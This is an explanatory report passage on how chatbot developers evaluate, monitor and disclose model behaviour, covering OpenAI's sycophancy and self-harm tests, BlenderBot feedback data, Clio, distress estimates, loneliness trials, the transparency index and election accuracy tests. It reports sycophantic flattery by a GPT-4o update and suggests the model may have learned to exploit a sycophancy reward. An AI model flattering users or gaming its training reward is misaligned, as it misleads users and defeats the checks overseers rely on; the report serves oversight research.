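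The offline score is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and the model may have learned to exploit it. The live result is more convincing because it comes from random samples of answers to real users, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a different grader for those answers.

Some users found the new model cold. OpenAI made it warmer and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but gave no figures in the post, which is quoted on its forum in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. Two later OpenAI cards, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), have no sycophancy score. They do include emotional reliance, which is related but different, since a chatbot can flatter a business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it. OpenAI may well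 have continued to test for sycophancy, but readers can't follow the trend from these cards.

OpenAI faced another disagreement between tests in November 2025, when GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, both offline and in the live test, though the live result was very uncertain. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate further. The model was still better than the August version, so the decision may have been reasonable, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI followed a rule.

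In March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant gave a smaller share of acceptable answers to difficult self-harm prompts than its predecessor, 88.4% compared with 93.6%, according to figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The live experiment showed no increase in bad answers, and OpenAI released the model, promising to investigate why the tests disagreed. It made the same promise about GPT-5.5 Instant in May and about GPT-5.6 Sol in August, when Sol's self-harm results conflicted in the same way.

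As in April 2025, OpenAI released a model with a favourable live result despite a warning from another test. This time the live experiments counted harmful answers directly instead of recording only what users liked, which is an improvement. But in the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI warns that such answers are so rare, and its A/B tests so small, that the results have wide margins of error. Finding no increase in harmful answers is therefore a weak reason to set aside a worse offline score.

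These cases don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise to let behaviour problems block a release. A blocked version would probably never get a system card, so outsiders mostly see the updates that passed.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is often why they return, but users also returned to HH.

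Lawsuits now dispute whether the sycophancy was an accident. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, which bears on Georgetown Law's question about who authorised the update. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it continues to add safeguards. The A/B results and the testers' Slack messages could show whether anyone had identified the sycophancy before the release, if these cases force OpenAI to hand over internal documents.

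## Monitoring a chatbot after release

Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000. If a company grades n randomly chosen test conversations and the failure rate is r, then

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − r)^n.

If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly, the chance of seeing no bad conversations in 3,000 tests is 0.9999^3,000, or 74%. The company will probably see nothing wrong and release the chatbot. If people then have a million conversations a day with it, about 100 will go badly every day.

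A test of n conversations with no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. For 3,000 conversations, that is 1 in 1,000, so a chatbot that has a million conversations a day could pass the test and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 conversations without a failure. One failure in 3,000 conversations isn't much more informative, because the true rate could be anything from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

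These formulas also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, which deliberately difficult prompts don't. Companies therefore have to keep looking after release.

### What users report

In August 2022, Meta put a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. It was much weaker than today's chatbots, but Meta published its users' feedback in unusual detail. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs-down. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the early data, users liked 4.0% of the largest model's messages and disliked about 3.0%. They marked 0.16%, or about 15 of 9,197 messages, as rude or inappropriate.

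In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the first three and a half months after the chatbot's release, covering about 2.8 million chatbot messages. Only 31% of users gave any feedback. To check the feedback's quality, they had three crowd workers judge each message in a sample.

| User's reaction | Chatbot messages | Share that crowd workers rated good |
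|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Disliked: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Disliked: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Disliked: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

The feedback had some value, since crowd workers rated disliked messages worse than the rest, but they still considered about half of the disliked messages good. More importantly, most bad messages got no reaction. If the sample is representative, users disliked about 29,000 bad messages and didn't react to roughly 460,000, which means they disliked only about 6% of the bad messages. Crowd workers can misjudge messages because users know better what they wanted, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

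### Hostile users

Many BlenderBot users were not trying to have a normal conversation. Crowd workers rated 31% of users' messages as bad, and 42% of those (about 13% of all user messages) as rude or inappropriate. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of conversations met this definition. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since one flagged message is enough in any conversation with fewer than 20. Still, the chatbot gave inappropriate answers four times as often in these conversations (2.4% compared with 0.59%).

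Hostile users can also give false feedback, for instance by liking an abusive answer. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter it out. They trained a model on some of the users' labels, had it predict the others, and counted how often each user's labels contradicted the predictions. They discarded everything from users with too many contradictions, and only the contradicting labels from the other users.

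In the main test, half of the simulated users were trolls who gave the wrong label, safe or unsafe, to 80% of their messages. A safety classifier trained on all the labels was wrong 31% of the time. Discarding suspicious individual labels reduced this to 19%, and also discarding suspicious users reduced it to 12%. Judging a user's whole record works better because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. But when the trolls sent only subtly abusive messages and labelled them all safe, filtering raised the error rate from 21% to 28%, perhaps because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of that kind of abuse.

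Filtering made less difference to BlenderBot's own feedback. Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether crowd workers would rate a message good. The model was right 80.7% of the time when trained on some 94,000 reactions from users, 82.0% after the researchers filtered out unreliable users, and 88.8% when trained instead on about 23,000 crowd-worker judgements. The test favoured the crowd workers' data because other crowd workers had supplied the correct answers, but the result suggests that a company shouldn't rely on filtered feedback alone.

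### Releasing to a few users first

A staged rollout limits the damage from a failure that tests missed. The company gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and keeps the old version ready to restore. Meta used only limited advertising to attract the first users of BlenderBot 3.

Suppose a company gives a new version to 1% of its users, who have 10,000 conversations a day. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure within three days. But if users report only 6% of failures, the company must wait about 50 days for the same chance of receiving a report. The delay could be shorter for dangerous answers, which people may report more readily than dull ones. Still, a rollout that reaches everyone within a day or two leaves the company little time to learn from complaints.

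OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it had kept the old version available. A company can also leave a random group of users on the old version for some weeks after the rollout, as a control group. It can then tell whether the new model caused a later rise in complaints.

### Checking conversations automatically

A classifier can examine every conversation, including those nobody complains about. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes 25 classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used to find emotional conversations. Each is a language model given a written question, such as whether the chatbot calls the user "honey" or "sweetie". Five check for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 check for specific signs and, to save computing time, run only on conversations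 that a related broad classifier has flagged.

The researchers ran these classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading the conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and followed about 6,000 of its heaviest users for up to three months. Most of these users triggered most classifiers in less than 1% of their conversations, but a small number triggered some classifiers in more than half, which an average over all users would have hidden.

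The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses. Among the roughly 400 heavy users who responded and had enough English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers measure something real. But the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed many of the voice users it was meant to cover.

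Classifiers can estimate satisfaction too. The model that predicted crowd workers' ratings of BlenderBot could score all the messages that users hadn't rated, and reached 89.2% accuracy with both kinds of training data. Shuster and colleagues also mention inferring satisfaction from what the user writes next. If somebody writes "That's not what I asked", the previous answer probably failed. But a flattering answer would count as a success if the user thanked the chatbot for it.

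A classifier that works well on test data can do badly on real traffic. BlenderBot's safety classifier scored between 80 and 94 on standard datasets, on a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards both catching unsafe messages and avoiding false alarms. On messages from the public website, it scored 51. Retraining it on those messages raised the score to 98. Part of the gap arose because the old classifier had already blocked the unsafe answers it could recognise, so only the ones it missed remained in the data. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most*. Some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

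### Finding problems nobody has listed

Somebody has to think of a problem before writing a classifier for it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find unexpected patterns in conversations with Claude:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private information.
2. A program groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a description.
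4. The system arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can search.

Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts therefore see topics, such as help with debugging code, rather than what a particular person wrote.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a company can afford to run Clio regularly.

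Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. This misuse is hard to detect in a single conversation because a request for a web article looks harmless unless hundreds of accounts make nearly the same one. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups of conversations with the flags from its own safety classifiers to find topics where the classifiers were too strict or too lenient.

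The same privacy rules make Clio less suitable for finding rare failures. Suppose it discards groups with fewer than 50 conversations. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten examples, too few to appear as a group. A sample of a million would contain about 100, but an analyst would see them only if Clio grouped them together. Lowering the minimum would reveal rarer problems, but also more about individual users. Even the existing safeguards don't guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from summaries of this kind.

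### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health emergency or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It gave only percentages, so the last column converts them to numbers of users, based on the figure of 800 million weekly users in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

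| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

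OpenAI based the estimates on the written guides it also used in its safety tests. It did not publish how often its system missed people in distress or flagged others by mistake. Because such cases are rare, false flags can easily outnumber them. Suppose 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 560 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The total of 1,559 would be more than twice the true number.

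A company can correct the count if it knows the false-alarm rate, as with an LLM judge, but here it would need to know that rate very precisely. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, it would have to check about 380,000 users who show no signs by hand.

Counting users rather than messages can magnify a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and the company counts a user if it flags any of their messages. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week then has a 0.5% chance of being counted, more than three times OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. OpenAI hasn't said how it combined messages into a figure for each user. It warned that the estimates could change materially as its definitions and methods improved, so a later rise or fall wouldn't necessarily mean that users had changed.

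A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to 7.8%, if they were different people each week. The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse either, since many people may turn to it because they are already distressed.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

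To study cause and effect, OpenAI and MIT also ran a randomised trial. They recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The full report on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), suggests holidays or the season as possible causes.

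People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a bad month at work, could have led to both heavier use and loneliness. The link was also fairly weak. Time spent with ChatGPT accounted for about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

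In a study that randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by voice or text, voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than text users who spent the same amount of time with it. Voice users talked for longer on average, so comparing only people with equal usage partly undoes the random assignment and weakens the result. The advantage also shrank with heavy use, and people who used the neutral voice a lot socialised less than comparable text users.

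In ordinary traffic, most of the classifiers found emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, voice didn't clearly increase such signs. People who want an emotional conversation therefore probably choose voice, and a company that looked only at its traffic might wrongly blame the voice feature. But trial participants had to talk daily, sometimes about assigned topics, so the trial may have missed attachments that form only when people use a chatbot as they like.

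Later trials included the comparison that this one lacked. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), it had 183 participants, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. With two groups of about 90, though, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed a small effect on loneliness.

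*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) instead had people give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and reported seeing more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. This is the strongest evidence here that ordinary use of an assistant can increase loneliness, but participants knew what they were giving up, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The result doesn't contradict the word-game trial, because breaking an established habit may have a different effect from adding ten minutes of conversation to someone's day.

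Observational studies can cover longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed people twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained use of Character.AI to lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about those who did not respond.

None of these comparisons shows a developer which feature to change. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer, because it adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. Over 20 daily sessions, the effects depended on both the strength of this trait and the length of exposure. A company could similarly compare two versions of its chatbot, measuring loneliness as well as retention. Phang and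 colleagues argue that users should know about such experiments and agree to take part. The results would then come from volunteers, who may not include the people most attached to the chatbot.

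## How much of this practice is public

Companies have published a lot about how they test reply suggestions and chatbots, but they rarely publish every kind of evidence about the same system. The table summarises the main public accounts of seven systems. "Some" means figures for only part of the system or for a substitute, and "little" means an isolated figure at most.

| System | Offline scores | Human ratings | Live results | Safety results | Absolute live figures | Failed or weaker versions | Data others can use |
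|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail Smart Reply | Yes | Little | Yes | Little | Some | Yes | Little |
| Skype suggestions | Little | Yes | Yes | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| Outlook suggestions | Yes | Some | Yes | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| XiaoIce | Little | Little | Yes | Little | Yes | Little | Little |
| Chai | Little | Little | Yes | Little | Some | Some | Little |
| Meta's characters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Little | Yes | Little |
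| ChatGPT | Yes | Some | Some | Yes | Some | Yes | Some |

All seven accounts include live results, but only XiaoIce's gives its main live measures as absolute numbers. Only ChatGPT's has detailed safety results. The account of Meta's characters gives the fullest description of how a model gets from training to release.

These seven systems probably make the industry look more open than it is, because the table includes only systems with published accounts. Nie and colleagues write that the design and methods of Character.AI and Replika, two well-known companion apps, remain opaque.

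### Lifts without baselines

Meta reports the live effect of each character model only as a percentage. Version 13 raised engagement depth by 19.4%. If depth counts messages, that would mean about two more a week if active users had been sending ten, or about 39 more if they had been sending 200.

Irvine and colleagues report only lifts over the control group because Chai's users changed from one test to the next. That change wouldn't prevent a company from also reporting the control group's average beside each lift.

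The Alibaba team that tested suggested questions said, more convincingly, that the absolute rates were commercially sensitive. A rival could use them to judge how valuable a feature is. But Google published the share of mobile replies that people wrote with Smart Reply, and Microsoft published XiaoIce's turns per session. Both figures were impressive, so companies may be more willing to publish numbers that make them look good.

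A company that wants to hide a rate also has to hide the size of its test groups. Suppose the measure is the share of users who do something at least once, such as tapping a suggestion. If each group has n users and the lift has a 95% margin of ±m, written as a fraction, a reader can work out the approximate share:

share ≈ 1 / (1 + n × m² / 7.7).

If each group has a million users and the margin is ±2%, readers can calculate that the share is about 1.9%. This may be one reason the Skype and Meta papers give the percentage of users or traffic in each group but not the number of people. Without that number, readers can't check the margins either.

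Some companies also leave the measure undefined, as Meta did with engagement. In its 2025 account of how it tests ChatGPT updates, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the results it looks at, but doesn't name the patterns or give a figure for any of the tests. Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for this, because a rival would gain little from learning whether engagement means messages or minutes. Readers need to know which one the company is trying to increase.

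### Successes and failures

Publication bias occurs when favourable results are more likely to be published. It exaggerates effects even when every published result is reported accurately. Suppose a company tests many updates that each raise engagement by 1%, and each test's estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the company publishes only the statistically significant gains, an estimate must exceed 3.9% to be published, and about 7% of the tests will reach that by chance. The published gains will then average 4.8%, almost five times the true effect.

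Nobody outside the companies can measure this bias, because the companies don't publish lists of the experiments they ran. Nie and colleagues write that Meta runs an A/B test for every model update and every promising change to its training method. They report results only for the eight released versions, three versions from before the launch and a handful of other changes, so many more tests probably went unreported.

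Meta reported all eight releases, including the disappointing version 12, so they are fairly safe from publication bias. It also published the three small experiments from before the launch, although half of their six results were too uncertain to rule out no change.

The failures that companies publish are ones they have already fixed or improved on, or ones that users have already noticed. Google described a weak early version of its faster Smart Reply after fixing it, and Meta described version 12 after releasing better ones. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with GPT-4o after users had noticed the problem. The public record lacks projects that companies abandoned for good and released versions that did harm nobody noticed. Registering tests in advance, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4, would help reveal the abandoned projects, because readers could see which results never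 appeared.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic outside assessment covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

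The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Nearly all the developers published some test results, but few published enough for anyone to repeat the tests.

| What the developer discloses | Developers, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
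| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Without the information in the last row, a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the questions before.

Developers disclosed even less about what happens after release. On average, they met 25% of the criteria on usage data and 29% of those on impact, which covers who uses a model and for what. Google and Meta met none of the five usage criteria, OpenAI met one, and Anthropic met three. No developer published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

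The index is a limited guide to chatbots. It rewards disclosure, so a developer can score well by openly describing poor tests. It also covers models rather than products, and its questions leave out some of the most relevant evidence. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI has disclosed much more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health, but no question in the index covers such disclosures.

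The drop from 58 in 2024 is also hard to interpret because only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. For Anthropic and five others, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent and may have missed something. Refusing to submit a report is a kind of secrecy, but it isn't the same as withdrawing information that used to be public.

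Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which draws on more than 150 documents about 13 organisations, similarly concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

### Privacy, competition and liability

Privacy justifies keeping people's messages secret, which is why outside researchers work with Reddit comments or old Enron emails instead of the mail that Gmail and Outlook handle. But it is a poor reason to withhold averages, since a click-through rate over millions of people reveals nothing about any one of them. Partnership on AI notes that companies hosting their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. Very rare problems are an exception, because describing them could identify someone.

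Companies that declined to take part in the transparency index gave other reasons. One argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Another said its team was too busy, which is plausible but needn't stop it from taking part later.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Individual chatbot users have less use for a technical report and no power to demand one. If this is right, competition puts the least pressure to disclose on the companies whose chatbots reach the most people. IBM's score of 95 shows that a developer can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM has no mass-market chatbot to protect.

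Fear of lawsuits is harder to dismiss. Wan and colleagues note that capability results help to sell a model, while reports of its risks could be used by people suing the company. Failure rates from one of Meta's internal red-team exercises became evidence in court. The same fear could discourage testing as well as publication. A law that required companies to publish their results but not to test would let the least careful company report the least.

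### Testing live products from outside

When a company doesn't publish its evaluations, researchers can still question its chatbot and check the answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The testers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked about 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

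Gardner (2026) published the interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three of these questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Of the voting questions asked in Spanish, 32% got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

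These figures depend on what the testers count as a mistake. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer can still be accurate in what it says, so the difference between the figures doesn't mean the chatbots improved between September and October.

According to McQue's NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive when the October answers were collected, because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version.

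A developer interface, or API, lets a program send questions straight to a model, so a small team can collect 150,000 answers. But the consumer product may add standing instructions, web search, filters and a memory of the user, any of which can change the answer. Some companies also give researchers free API credits, which makes it even cheaper to test the model this way instead of testing the product the public uses.

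The difference is especially important for voting. A model learns from a fixed set of data, so it has to look up any deadline that changed afterwards. Anthropic writes that Claude can find current information when web search is on. OpenAI announced in an October 20 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included information on registration, deadlines and polling places from the organisation Democracy Works. A program using the developer interface probably wouldn't have received this information, and neither would anyone who asked ChatGPT before the feature went live.

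Anthropic's objection is therefore reasonable in principle, but it doesn't show that Claude did better in the consumer version. One of the company's own tests doesn't show this either. It used more than 600 variations of questions about the midterms to see whether Claude started a web search, but a chatbot can search and still give the wrong date. A small direct comparison would settle the matter. By the standard sample-size formula, about 170 answers from each version would be enough to detect a drop in the error rate from one in three to one in five.

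In January 2024, AI Democracy Projects (2024) had more than 40 election officials and AI experts test five models on 26 questions. None of the models correctly stated that Texas bans campaign hats at polling places. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, two companies blamed the developer interface for their missing election safeguards. Managers at Meta and Google expected their consumer chatbots to do better, and Anthropic planned to add its safeguards to its own chatbot first. If it does, other companies' products built on the same model may lack them, so the developer version is worth testing separately.

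Testers can avoid the problem by using the consumer product, but they then get far fewer answers. States United's *AI and Elections* is based on 402 responses collected in January and February 2026 from a free ChatGPT account, from Google's AI in a private browser window, and from a Google account with a history of reading election sceptics. This set-up can show whether a user's history affects the answers. The output of Google's AI also changed during the project, a problem that testers can't avoid by choosing a different interface. An outside test describes a product on the days it was tested, and the company can change the product afterwards without telling anyone.

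Even a perfect test by outsiders leaves out much of what companies know. Outsiders choose the questions, so they can measure how often a chatbot answers them incorrectly but not how often people ask them. They also can't randomly assign a company's users to two versions of its product and compare how many return.

### What companies must disclose, and to whom

Governments can demand information that companies won't volunteer. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they run companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. That autumn California passed Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and Senate Bill 53, on the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The table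 gives the main requirements as enacted.

| Source of the duty | What the company provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| FTC orders | How it tests and monitors companions for harm, and how it makes money from engagement | The FTC |
| California, companion chatbots | Its procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | The public |
| California, companion chatbots | From July 2027, yearly numbers of referrals to crisis services | A state office, which publishes the data |
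| California, most powerful models | A safety framework and, for new models, summaries of risk assessments | The public |
| California, most powerful models | Reports of critical safety incidents | The state's emergency office |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | The public |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, on request | The EU's AI Office |

The FTC's questions come closest to covering the practices in this report, because they address testing before and after release as well as the business reasons for engagement. But the companies send their answers to the commission, which can publish a report on what it learns but can't reveal trade secrets. A company could well argue that its retention figures are trade secrets.

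Disclosure to the public is narrower. California's law on powerful models concerns catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons, and lets companies black out sensitive passages. It doesn't cover chatbots that flatter users or make them lonelier. Wan and colleagues note that the EU's act requires little public disclosure from model developers, mainly about training data. The EU could start imposing penalties in August 2026. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, encourages companies to consider publishing more. When the index appeared, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed the code. Meta hadn't, but the act still applies to it.

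California's yearly numbers of crisis referrals will be public, but hard to interpret. A chatbot that refers 10,000 people to crisis services may have recognised 90% of about 11,000 people in danger, or 10% of 100,000. A company that improves its detection will report more referrals, and may look worse than one that misses nearly everyone. To judge the safeguard, readers would also need an estimate of how many people it missed.

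When a company discloses its evaluations confidentially to a regulator, officials can ask follow-up questions and see material that would endanger privacy or security if published. But users can't use confidential disclosures to compare products, and researchers can't find the mistakes in them. The mismatch in Meta's figures for wrongful refusals is visible only because Meta published them. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure.

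Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Auditors with access to internal experiments could check group sizes, definitions and abandoned versions, which outsiders can't see through a chatbot account. If the auditors report only to the company or the government, the public will know that an audit took place but won't know its results.
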